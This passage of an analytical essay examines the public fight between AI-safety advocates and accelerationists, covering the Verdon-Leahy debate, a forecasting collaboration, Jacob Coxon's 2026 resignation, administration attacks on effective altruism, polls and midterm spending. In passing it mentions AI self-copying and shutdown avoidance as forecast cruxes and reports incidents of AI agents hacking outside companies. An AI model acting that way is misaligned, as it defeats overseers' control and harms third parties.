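Verdon and Bayeslord had talked to critics before Verdon's identity became public. In *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate*, an episode of the podcast Moment of Zen that ran more than two hours, the two still-anonymous founders debated AI safety with Erik Torenberg, Dan Romero and Nathan Labenz. According to the published list of topics, they spent ten minutes on pushback against e/acc and then 18 minutes on the case for AI safety. Later they discussed whether society would botch AI as it had botched nuclear power, and whether people are now in the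 same position as the Neanderthals before modern humans arrived.

The last topic on the list, "Doomerism has an unpriced opportunity cost of upside," uses the insult, but it also claims that people who want to slow AI down forget to count the benefits they would delay. A listener could argue against that claim. Because a label and an argument can appear in the same sentence, counting how often people say "doomer" wouldn't show how much discussion the word had replaced.

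The longest well-documented meeting between the camps is the debate between Verdon and Leahy, released in February 2024 as ML Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024). The title suggests a fight, and the show introduced Leahy as "the world's second-most famous AI doomer." The recording lasts about three hours, and the moderator stayed out of it almost entirely. These were some of the main topics, with lengths calculated from the show's list of chapters:

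| Topic | Minutes | The issue behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether any technology should be banned | 16 | Whether opposition to bans has exceptions |
| Leaded gasoline | 8 | What to do about a profitable product that poisons people |
| Growth and value | 13 | Whether growth is good in itself or for what it brings |
| "Is" and "ought" | 10 | Whether a tendency of the universe is a reason to help it along |
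| Publishing designs for F-16 fighter jets | 10 | Whether everyone should have access to dangerous technology |
| Offense and defense | 8 | Whether new technology helps attackers more than defenders |
| Morality and value | 15 | What a good future would contain |
| Institutions and regulation | 36 | Who could restrain a technology without becoming too powerful |

Only about five minutes of the debate between the "doomer" and the accelerationist come under the heading "AI discussion," with another nine on existential risk and planning near the end. This would make sense if their disagreement about AI depends on more general ones. For example, they spent six minutes on a method for causing false vacuum collapse, a hypothetical event in which space falls into a lower-energy state and destroys everything in its path. Someone who opposed every ban on technology would have to let whoever discovered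 such a method tell everyone. If they would make an exception, they have accepted that some technologies are too dangerous to spread freely, and can then argue about whether advanced AI is one of them.

ML Street Talk describes Verdon as emphasizing growth, adaptability and the dangers of too much legislation and central control. Leahy challenged his claims about markets and argued about the need for regulation. They discussed how competition encourages innovation and how a society can keep power from becoming too concentrated. The second topic was useful to discuss because many e/acc supporters fear concentrated power.

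### The two Verdons

Mowshowitz took timestamped notes on the debate and was surprisingly pleased with it. He thought that he, Leahy and Verdon had remarkably similar models of how the world works, and noted that Leahy had observed this too. The remaining differences were few but important enough to change the key decisions. Mowshowitz also thought Verdon asked Leahy some excellent questions, many of which had no good answers yet.

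Verdon even conceded, briefly but clearly, that growth and free energy (the energy available to do useful work) were not the only things he valued for their own sake. This weakens the theory that he and Yudkowsky want completely different futures, but doesn't refute it, because a person can value several things and still care very little about whether humanity survives.

Mowshowitz found faults in the debate. Both debaters kept using the phrase "bait and switch," meaning that someone makes a modest claim and then replaces it with a much stronger one. For instance, someone might say that regulators often make mistakes, then conclude that governments should leave AI alone. Mowshowitz thought Verdon did this several times. The debaters also spent much more of the first two hours examining Verdon's positions than Leahy's, so Leahy had an easier time. But both men said afterward that it had been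 a good discussion.

After the debate, Verdon returned to Twitter, where he called Leahy's performance grandstanding, invited Yudkowsky to debate him, and resumed what Mowshowitz described as an endless stream of memes. He also claimed that Leahy had called for violence. In the debate, Leahy had been talking about the limits society puts on competition, which the state ultimately backs with force. Mowshowitz thought bringing up violence was a tactical mistake but saw no threat in it. Verdon had apparently thought much the same during the debate, when he pointed out the mistake without seeming worried.

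Mowshowitz described several versions of Verdon. He would have been happy to work with the most careful one, and would have welcomed a bolder one who overstated things into any civil discussion. He called the one on Twitter a lying troll, in ruder words. That version posted before and after the debate but did not appear during it.

Because this compares Verdon with himself, it rules out the simplest explanation of the hostility, that he couldn't argue any other way. His reaction to Leahy's remark is especially informative because the remark was the same both times and only the setting had changed. Leahy could immediately explain what he meant in a live conversation, whereas on Twitter Verdon was writing for his followers, on a site whose ranking algorithm tended to favor angry posts.

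The comparison can't show that Twitter caused Verdon's behavior, because too many other things were different. The debate was long, spoken and moderated, and Verdon had agreed to face Leahy. He might have been just as polite to Leahy in a long written exchange, or just as rude to someone else on video. He might also have chosen to be reasonable with a critic and combative with his fans because each approach worked. Mowshowitz, a single observer judging an opponent, admitted that nobody could know which version was real. A better test would randomly assign pairs of opponents to argue on Twitter or on a call, then have people rate the transcripts without knowing which was which.

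*Debate experiments at The Curve, LessOnline and Manifest* suggests that live debaters have to think about how they look to the audience, which stops them from admitting they are wrong. To test this, the organizer looked for ways to protect the debaters' status and ran two debates with firmer moderation than usual. In one, Sayash Kapoor faced Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027. Their groups have published a joint list of what they agree on, so strong public disagreement doesn't have to prevent cooperation.

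Two years later, Verdon was still willing to talk in front of people he opposed. In July 2026 he gave an interview at Lighthaven, where the video residency he had called evil is held. He could easily have declined, though an interview doesn't test a position as hard as a debate does.

These meetings show that hostility didn't end discussion between the camps, but not how many other discussions it prevented. Verdon and Leahy were well known, so people noticed when they agreed or refused to debate. If a graduate student decided not to post an argument because of the likely replies, there would be no record of that decision.

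### Eight weeks of mostly polite argument

Hostility may have prevented many discussions, but it is unclear whether they would have changed anyone's mind. A project run in April and May 2023 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to predict future events, helps answer this question. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were skeptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it, as they describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

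Nine of the 11 skeptics were "superforecasters," people with unusually good records of predicting events. All 11 had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100 in an earlier tournament. They also had a reputation for careful reasoning. The concerned participants were researchers who worked on AI safety or knew a lot about AI. The institute expected them to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10%, and looked for people who could explain their views clearly and work well with others.

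The project's discussions took place under very different conditions from those on Twitter. The typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum and had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other group. On the calls they summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these hour-long calls and stepped in on the forum the few times an exchange became combative. Most of the skeptics also attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk.

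The groups' median forecasts still differed enormously at the end:

| Forecast | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (start) | 0.10% | 25% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (end) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
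| AI causes at least one of several terrible outcomes within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Much of the concerned group's fall from 25% to 20% had little to do with the skeptics. Six people in that group lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had started taking the danger more seriously after GPT-4 came out. Only one gave a reason that sounds like an argument from the project, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived. In the skeptical group, five people raised their estimates and four lowered them, excluding one who had made a typing error.

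To count as an existential catastrophe, an event short of extinction had to keep the human population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A disaster that killed 99% of people would not count if the survivors recovered. But this strict definition doesn't explain most of the gap, because the groups also gave very different answers about AI killing 60% of people.

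The two groups' long-run forecasts were much closer. Both expected AI to overtake people at most mental work this century, and both saw a substantial chance of a terrible outcome within a thousand years. The skeptics thought change would come slowly and society would have time to respond. The concerned group started from the comparison also made in the Moment of Zen discussion of Neanderthals, that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for less intelligent ones.

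Several skeptics also considered their own estimates worryingly high. One wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should get the same policy response as a 25% chance, since both were far too high. On Twitter, this person's very low p(doom) would have put them in the opposite camp from people whose policies they might well support.

### Why no single question could settle it

The participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on 33 of them. They wanted questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's estimates of the danger. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown.

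This question mattered to both groups for different reasons. Skeptics mostly distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a real demonstration. Concerned participants would be reassured if years of further progress produced no such abilities. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

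That is less disappointing than it sounds, because consistent forecasters can't expect to change their minds very much on average. Someone's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. In an example from the project's report, a person who puts the risk at 25% thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, they will lower their estimate to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, they will raise it to 29.7%:

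0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

So this person would change their mind dramatically in one case, but thinks that case is unlikely. The limits are even tighter for a skeptic at 0.1%, who can't, without contradicting themselves, see more than a 10% chance of later raising their estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of being at 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. A reasonable person may therefore have no answer when an opponent on Twitter demands to know what single event would change their mind.

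The two groups also tended to need different evidence to change their minds. The concerned participants' best cruxes were about whether researchers would learn to give AI systems the right goals, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Some topics often argued about in public, such as AI's near-term economic effects and its progress on many specific abilities, were weak cruxes.

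AI progress alone might not resolve much of the disagreement, as the International Mathematical Olympiad illustrates. In the earlier tournament, superforecasters predicted that AI would first win a gold medal there in 2035, and experts predicted 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. Both groups expected it too late, but the experts were closer, which counts in their favor. Still, a skeptic who had always expected very capable AI this century could accept the result and doubt that such a system would kill everyone.

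Another informative question for each group was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues thought this was most likely because people expect peers they trust to respond to good evidence. Another reason may be that people don't like to disagree with their friends. If so, a fight between camps could make it harder for anyone to be the first to change their mind, even when all the arguments are available.

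### What the participants still missed

At the end of the project, both groups could summarize most of each other's best arguments. Seven of the 11 skeptics and six of the 11 concerned participants said they were satisfied with the other group, while one skeptic and three concerned participants were dissatisfied. Some people still complained that their opponents had misunderstood them.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* summarizes a project that brought together skeptics and people concerned about AI risk. In a reply, a reader pointed out that the skeptics had left an important argument out of their summary of the concerned group's case. It was that group's first argument, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The skeptics' own first argument was the reverse, that many things would have to go wrong for humanity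 to die out. The groups seem to have disagreed about which outcome needed a special explanation, and two months of discussion hadn't made that clear to everyone.

The readers also argued about what the lack of agreement meant. One thought that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument probably isn't good enough if it fails to persuade smart people with good forecasting records. This reader suspected the concerned side of bias too, because people who work on AI safety would be among the most important people in history if they were right. Another reader replied that anyone predicting something unprecedented has to rely on theory.

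The superforecasters' records are a good reason to take their views seriously but don't prove them right. Most of the evidence on forecasting skill comes from questions about politics and world events that resolve within two years, and this question runs to 2100. Still, the failure to agree showed outsiders that the case for a high risk can leave good forecasters unconvinced even when capable people explain it at length in a civil discussion.

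### Who would have learned from the missing debates?

Eighty hours of discussion moved the median skeptic only from 0.10% to 0.12%, so an evening with Dwarkesh Patel probably wouldn't have changed Verdon's mind about AI. The last step of the crowding-out argument is therefore wrong if "useful" means that the two camps would have agreed. But the project was small, and the institute had recruited people because they disagreed strongly. People with less settled opinions might have moved further.

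Opponents can also learn something without changing sides. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports the views of scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave more complicated answers. One had learned when a collaborator's intuition held and when their own did. In the AI debate, opponents might similarly agree that a particular danger is serious only if systems can copy themselves without help, and researchers could then test whether systems can do this.

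The audience probably has the most to gain from a debate. At the Harvard talk that Kestin and Soares studied, newcomers started with about the same risk estimates as everyone else but changed them the most. Koçak and colleagues also argue that identifying the reasons for a disagreement can help the public and policymakers even when it doesn't help the opponents. When Verdon turns down a debate, an undecided listener loses more than he does, because Verdon already knows his own arguments and has probably heard most of his critics'.

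Better discussion could also have helped people find policies that don't require agreement about p(doom). A skeptic who thinks 1% is far too high and a safety researcher who says 20% could both want independent tests for self-copying and resistance to shutdown, since the results would matter to both. Arguing about whether someone is a "doomer" is unlikely to lead to such policies.

After the Leahy debate, ML Street Talk linked to a map of its arguments made with the Society Library, a non-profit that catalogs the claims in public controversies. People could use the map to look up what each man had said about bans or regulation without watching all three hours. But anyone who saw only Verdon's tweets would have thought Leahy wanted violence, which Leahy hadn't said.

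## Whether the fight brought attention to both sides

A public fight can make an obscure argument well known, even if it does so unfairly. Someone who knew the Leahy debate only from Verdon's tweets would have misunderstood Leahy, but would have learned that people disagree about whether AI might kill everyone. The fight over AI risk drew plenty of attention in late 2023 and far more in September 2026. It is harder to establish whether hostility caused that attention, or whether the attention changed anyone's mind.

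### Attention, agreement and influence

People who say that a campaign "worked" can mean quite different things:

| | Meaning | How to measure it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | People notice an argument and think about it | Views, news stories, how many voters call the issue important | One person can produce many views, and coverage can be hostile |
| Agreement | People accept a claim or want a policy | The same survey question, asked repeatedly | A new wording can look like a change of opinion |
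| Influence | Decisions change | Laws, elections, appointments, companies' plans | Something else may have caused the decision |

Pollsters call the importance people give to an issue its salience, which can be very low even among people who believe something alarming about the issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, described a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran from 29 May to 3 June 2026. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% listed AI as one of their two top issues. Exactly a quarter of voters thought extinction was likely and did not list AI as a top issue.

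That leaves about 2% of voters who both expected extinction and made AI a priority. So most of the 6% who cared a lot about AI must have had another reason, such as jobs. Quite a lot of people already agreed with safety advocates that June, but hardly any of them were paying much attention to the issue.

Accelerationists had nearly the opposite problem. They could get policies they liked without persuading the public, as Trump had shown when he revoked Biden's AI order.

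### The Forbes article and the first fight

Forbes identified Guillaume Verdon as the man behind the pseudonym Beff Jezos on 1 December 2023, after comparing voice recordings of Verdon and Jezos. Verdon confirmed it, declared victory and began promoting his start-up, Extropic, now that far more people knew his name.

Mowshowitz condemned Forbes, although he believed Verdon's plans would probably kill everyone. He thought writers had every right to use a pseudonym and that nobody should expose them, whatever they advocated. He couldn't find anyone who defended the magazine, and the strongest criticism he saw came from Scott Alexander. The two camps briefly agreed, though on an issue unrelated to AI.

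The article also got Verdon more attention from his critics. Mowshowitz said he was writing at length about Beff Jezos because people were talking about him, and he wanted a reference for the next time they did. Readers who would never have followed an e/acc account learned what Mowshowitz thought the movement's founder believed.

By then, everyone who read a post by Garry Tan also saw "e/acc" next to his name. This gave the movement free publicity, but it is weak evidence that the movement changed minds, because according to bayeslord, many people in technology already held these beliefs before the movement named them.

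Journalists who presented the debate as a fight also needed someone to speak for each side. The Free Press quoted Liron Shapira on why a much smarter AI would defeat humans, so its readers got a short version of the case for AI risk. It is unclear how much these stories helped either side, because reporters had been writing about extinction since the open letter and the one-sentence statement that spring, neither of which depended on a quarrel with e/acc.

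The wider public doesn't seem to have become more worried about AI that autumn. In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov (2023) asked the same question on 20 November, during the fight over Sam Altman's job, and 43% of 1,989 adults were. The three-point fall is close to what chance alone could produce, but there is no sign of a rise. The November poll came before the Forbes article, so it can't measure the article's effect.

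### Mowshowitz's prediction

Mowshowitz had warned that accelerationists who framed the choice as "e/acc vs. decel" were in for a "rude awakening" outside technology circles, and he called their approach "almost designed to generate a backlash."

Only one part of Mowshowitz's prediction has clearly held up. The public did turn out to be unsympathetic to accelerationists. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans agreed with that title in late September 2026, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. Mowshowitz also implied that the accelerationists' manner would provoke people, which is much harder to test. Nearly half of Americans were already concerned about extinction in April 2023, when very few of them could have heard an accelerationist insult anybody, so they may simply have disliked the idea of faster AI.

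The writer Alexey Guzey expected the quarrel to pass and e/acc to be gone by the end of 2024. The movement's name did become less common, but in 2026 its insult for opponents was being used in the White House.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced in a thread on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent about three years at OpenAI before joining Anthropic that summer. At both companies he worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. He accused them of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives."

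Johnston (2026) reports in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that the thread had 173 million views by 25 September. Fewer people must have read it, since X counts a view whenever a post appears on a screen, even if the same person has seen it before. The thread still probably reached far more people than the largest e/acc audio conversations of 2023, which drew about 10,000 listeners.

Some of Coxon's former colleagues publicly agreed with him, including Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and put the risk of extinction above 10%. Ough (2026), in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, reports that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, were soon calling for action. Bernie Sanders proposed banning superintelligence. In Britain, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told Parliament that AI posed risks to national security.

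Within days, Amodei, Altman and Musk had all called for some way of slowing or pacing the development of the most advanced AI. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies had put their names to the same idea in July, but it received much less attention then than it did after one man's resignation.

Coxon's thread does not fit well with the view that the fight between accelerationists and doomers brought the safety side its audience. He targeted OpenAI and Anthropic, and Anthropic was the biggest corporate donor to the safety side's political campaigns. Accelerationists would have put Coxon and his former boss in the same camp. The most widely seen warning of the debate therefore came from a quarrel inside that camp, and the accelerationists attacked only afterward.

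### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

The Trump administration responded the following week. A Pentagon account posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Trump compared fears about AI to "Russiagate" and his own impeachments. On 14 September he told Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that "the whole thing is a hoax."

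David Sacks, an investor and podcast host who had been Trump's AI czar, used the phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" for organizations linked to effective altruism that wanted tougher regulation. The phrase adapts "military-industrial complex," President Eisenhower's name for the alliance between the armed forces and arms manufacturers. "Doomer" had once meant someone who expected oil to run out, but here it referred to a supposed network of donors, researchers and lobbyists. Calling the network an "industrial complex" implied that it had a motive for being wrong.

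Sacks had made a similar accusation while he was still in office. He claimed that Humans First, a group that campaigns for AI safety, was part of a shadowy effort by effective altruists to turn conservatives against the AI industry. One of its members, a conservative and an effective altruist, was furious and urged other effective altruists to fight back harder.

A more detailed memo circulated in the White House later in September. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, report that it was written by a political adviser to Trump who didn't work for the White House. The adviser accused effective altruists of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and named Amodei as one of the people who had built their network. Amodei says he isn't a member of the movement. The mention of shrimp refers to the movement's real interest in animal welfare, which has no bearing on whether AI is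 dangerous.

The administration also gave reasons that can be debated on their merits. It said the EA view of AI safety would put the United States at risk of falling behind China. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, adds that officials worried about a fall in the stock market, which AI companies had pushed up. Both are real drawbacks of slowing down if other countries don't, but neither is a reason to think the danger is a hoax.

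These attacks brought attention to effective altruism. Scribner had to explain the movement to Axios readers, in an article that doesn't mention e/acc. Forlini asked whether calling EA an enemy of America would neutralize it or give it "the biggest platform it's ever had." Two months after the thread, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an AFP report in Digital Journal, described EA as having gained mainstream attention along with accusations of alarmism and cult-like behavior.

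Hostile attention can still help a movement whose ideas sound reasonable once explained, but it helps less if people remember only the remarks about shrimp. The movement also had critics outside Trump's circle, including a Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company and told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were crazy and dangerous. People could also come to fear AI while disliking effective altruists, so a poll about AI is weak evidence of how the movement itself fared.

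### Was the thread a planned campaign?

Ben Goertzel, who has worked for decades on building AGI, thinks that Coxon's resignation was part of a planned media campaign. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, first accepted the simple story, in which a programmer looks hard at his work and becomes alarmed. He changed his mind after he and his son looked into Coxon's past:

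- In 2021, before working on large AI models, Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that had reportedly taken money from two EA funds.
- In 2022, he reportedly received a scholarship of $20,159 from a foundation whose founders also provide most of the money for EA causes. Goertzel calls the exact figure "online gossip."
- The EA career advisers at 80,000 Hours had long encouraged people to take jobs at AI companies and change them from inside.
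- Coxon told TIME that he hoped to do public work like that of the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario.

If Goertzel is right about the dates, Coxon was worried about AI before he helped build it, and he might have left frightened whatever he saw. This weakens one reason for listening to him, which is that a researcher who becomes frightened only after seeing the work has probably learned something frightening. Hubinger's agreement doesn't fully solve the problem, since many people join AI companies because they already fear AI.

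Goertzel has much weaker evidence that anyone planned the thread's success. His evidence shows that Coxon had contacts and shared their beliefs, but someone with the same history could also have resigned on his own, told a few friends and been astonished by the response. Goertzel himself thinks Coxon's fear seems heartfelt.

Parker Thayer, a researcher whom Ough quotes, found that accounts belonging to "AI doomers" had amplified the thread in its first minutes, which are crucial to how X ranks a post. He saw this as the start of a sophisticated public relations operation to help Democrats regulate AI. Musk replied that somebody had long been preparing the ground for this "psy op." He still agreed with much of the thread's message, and days later he was among the executives calling for a slowdown.

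The early amplification would be expected under almost any explanation, because the people most likely to see a safety researcher's post in its first minutes already follow safety researchers and would naturally share it.

Two days after the thread, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes a newsletter, gave a more modest explanation in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026). He called the episode "an opportunistic media coordination", not a mass political campaign. Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with The Wall Street Journal before posting. Lambert suspected, without proof, that Coxon had also told safety groups that morning and asked them to share the thread, which would be normal practice. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast the same day. Lambert thought nobody involved, including Coxon, knew how far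 the story would spread.

Lambert believed that Coxon was acting in good faith, and his opinion is useful evidence because he has little sympathy for the thread's main claim. He considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, and thinks that employees of the leading AI companies have lost touch with ordinary life.

Lambert's best argument is that people had resigned from AI companies or warned about extinction for years, and few outsiders noticed. He compares those earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. By September 2026 people were more receptive, because AI had made startling progress in mathematics and an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face had alarmed them. If much the same network of donors and activists had promoted the earlier warnings too, that network alone can't explain why this one spread so much further.

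Claims that the campaign was planned persisted. In late October, *INVESTIGATION* (Wang, 2026), published by The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, alleged a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. It named political committees, charities and research groups as parts of the network. Much of this is public, since EA donors have openly funded AI safety work for years and Anthropic's political donations are on record. But an open campaign for regulation doesn't mean that anyone staged Coxon's resignation. To show that, a critic would need messages, payments or drafts from before 8 September.

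### Ten thousand tweets

Tyler Johnston asked in an analysis for the online publication Model Republic whether the backlash against AI safety was itself a coordinated campaign. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts spreading criticism of safety advocates. He then sorted their posts into nine lines of attack and counted how often each appeared each day.

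The attacks included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult," tying AI safety to the "woke left," and criticizing the AI testing organization METR. Some accounts argued that existing liability laws made new regulation unnecessary, which is a serious policy argument and separate from the insults, even if the same people made both.

Johnston found that all the lines of attack had existed before, but that each spiked immediately after Coxon's resignation. He thinks a new essay by Amodei, "We Must Pace the Frontier," probably explains the sudden interest in METR. He also named the groups whose accounts were most active:

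- Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, two political groups with ties to the AI industry
- Alliance for the Future, which opposes regulation and doesn't disclose its donors
- Andreessen Horowitz, which pays for some of this political work
- the White House
- the All-In podcast, which has ties to the White House and to Innovation Council Action

Some of the most frequent posters had no known ties to the industry, and a few were on the left and dismissed fears about AI as hype. Johnston concluded that the charge of running an influence campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets."

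The analysis shows that people with money and power took part in the backlash. It can't show that industry figures made up most of it, because Johnston chose accounts that were already promoting the attacks, and that choice determined how prominent each group looked. A search with different keywords might have turned up thousands of angry users whom nobody was paying.

The spike is also hard to interpret without knowing how much these accounts posted about AI in total, because almost everyone who follows AI was posting more that week. Suppose an account normally posts 20 tweets a week about AI, and five of them attack safety advocates. After the resignation it posts 100, and 25 are attacks. The number of attacks has risen fivefold, but their share of the account's AI tweets hasn't changed.

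Johnston didn't run the same analysis on accounts that defended Coxon. Those accounts would probably also show a spike on the same day, with well-connected organizations near the center, much as Thayer claimed. Accounts that react together may be following a plan, or they may just have read the same news. A fair comparison would collect both groups by the same rules and look for signs of planning, such as identical wording or posts that appeared before the news.

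Johnston isn't a neutral observer either, because he campaigns on the conduct of AI companies. But he acknowledges that many well-funded groups are trying to publicize AI risk, and that any powerful interest group deserves skepticism. His evidence is most useful against the claim that only one side had an organized network.

### What the polls measured

The clearest change after the thread was that AI got more attention. Johnston cites data from Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works with Democrats, suggesting that the salience of AI rose more in one week than in the previous year. By his account, the organized backlash followed this rise in concern almost at once.

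Agreement is much harder to track. These polls from 2026 seem at first to show concern nearly tripling in four months:

| Poll | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June | It is likely that AI will drive humanity extinct | 27% |
| Politico, 13–15 September | AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University, released 30 September | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

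But the answer in each row is also easier to give than the one before. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 15% might, without changing their mind, call it unlikely, consider it a moderate risk and be very concerned about it. In the Politico poll, only 17% thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity.

Forlini used the 63% in that poll to suggest that anti-AI feeling had grown since the administration began its attacks, but the poll's dates don't support this. According to Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state news agency, the poll ran online from 13 to 15 September. Trump made his remark to Huang on 14 September, so many respondents must have answered before they could have heard it. There was also no earlier poll with the same question for comparison.

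The best comparison comes from Quinnipiac, which repeated a March poll question in September. In September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected the opposite, which the pollsters described as little changed since March. So six months of news, including Coxon's thread and the president's attacks, made hardly any difference to that opinion. But the question was about daily life, not extinction, and someone could easily become more afraid of a distant catastrophe while still finding a chatbot useful at work.

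Americans had been growing more worried about AI long before the thread. YouGov found that concern about AI ending the human race rose during 2025. In March 2026, 80% told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that they were very or somewhat concerned about AI in general, which left limited room for a further rise. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), based on a June survey, also described worry that had grown over several years. A poll in late September would probably have found a lot of concern even if Coxon had kept his job.

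The public's views differed in part from the safety camp's. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own, the danger that Coxon and most of the people called doomers emphasize. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, which would put them between Yudkowsky and Andreessen.

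Trump's attacks don't seem to have won the public over to his position. In the AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults that Labow describes, taken from 24 to 28 September, 31% approved of how he was dealing with AI. Most Republicans and an even larger share of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) summarizes a Reuters/Ipsos poll from early October, in which most voters also wanted new regulations. These polls don't show what people would have thought if Trump had said nothing.

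Although safety advocates had the public's attention, the Democrats did not gain much from opposing him either. In an AP-NORC poll on which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans and 39% trusted neither.

### The midterm elections

In November 2026 the fight produced measurable results for both sides. AI-focused political committees had spent $72.3 million by Gage's count, and 56% of voters in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. That figure isn't directly comparable to the 6% who had listed AI among their top two issues in June, because the exit poll asked about AI directly and included data centers, which surely led some voters to think of their electricity bills.

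The accelerationist side did badly in the elections. Leading the Future, which had received $25 million each from Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz, entered three competitive general-election races and lost them all. Nearly all the winning candidates it backed were in safe seats. It finished with more than $20 million unspent and said it was looking ahead to 2028. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna had given it another $25 million, although OpenAI's chief executive had called in September for slower development.

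Two groups that wanted to punish candidates for their ties to the AI industry saw every candidate they targeted lose. Tomorrow Together targeted six and Guardrails Alliance targeted five. Jon Husted of Ohio was on both lists, so 10 people lost in total. Nine of them were Republicans, in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the effect of this wave.

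The exception was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat. A national swing toward Democrats can't explain his defeat, so his race is better evidence that the attacks worked. But a single candidate can lose for many local reasons.

Public First, the network funded largely by Anthropic, provides a helpful comparison because it backed candidates from both parties. The guide names nine of them:

| Party | Won | Lost |
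|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 4 | 0 |
| Republicans | 1 | 4 |

Someone who knew only the candidates' parties could have predicted eight of these nine results. If support for AI safety had been decisive, the Republicans should have done better. Democrats did well whichever side of the AI debate paid for the advertisements. In one Florida district, Jared Moskowitz, the Democrat backed by the accelerationists, beat Scott Singer, the Republican backed by Public First.

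This problem affects the local votes on data centers less, because voters were deciding on a measure rather than a candidate with a party label. The industry lost nearly all of those votes, but voters can oppose a data center without having a view on whether AI could cause human extinction.

So after the election, politicians have reason to think that money from AI companies can be a liability, and they may act on that belief whether or not it is true. A senator who believes that a colleague lost a seat because of AI money will be more careful about taking it, even if the colleague actually lost because of the economy.

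### Did the attacks raise concern?

The public stayed worried about AI that month, which is consistent with three possible effects of the attacks on doomers and effective altruists. The attacks could have made people more worried by repeating the warning and giving Trump's opponents a reason to believe it. They could have made people less worried, but not enough to reverse the effect of Coxon's thread. Or they could have had very little effect compared with the thread, the AI companies' own warnings and a series of incidents in which AI agents hacked outside companies.

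Suppose researchers randomly assign people to read Coxon's warning, Trump's dismissal, both or neither, then ask how concerned they are about extinction. The results might look like this:

| What people read | Concerned |
|---|---|
| Neither | 50% |
| The warning only | 60% |
| The warning and the dismissal | 57% |
| The dismissal only | 48% |

In this invented example, the dismissal works because it lowers concern by two or three points. But if everyone had read the warning and then heard the dismissal, concern would still have risen from 50% to 57%, and a reporter who saw only those two figures might wrongly conclude that the attacks had backfired. They would have backfired if the third row were 65%.

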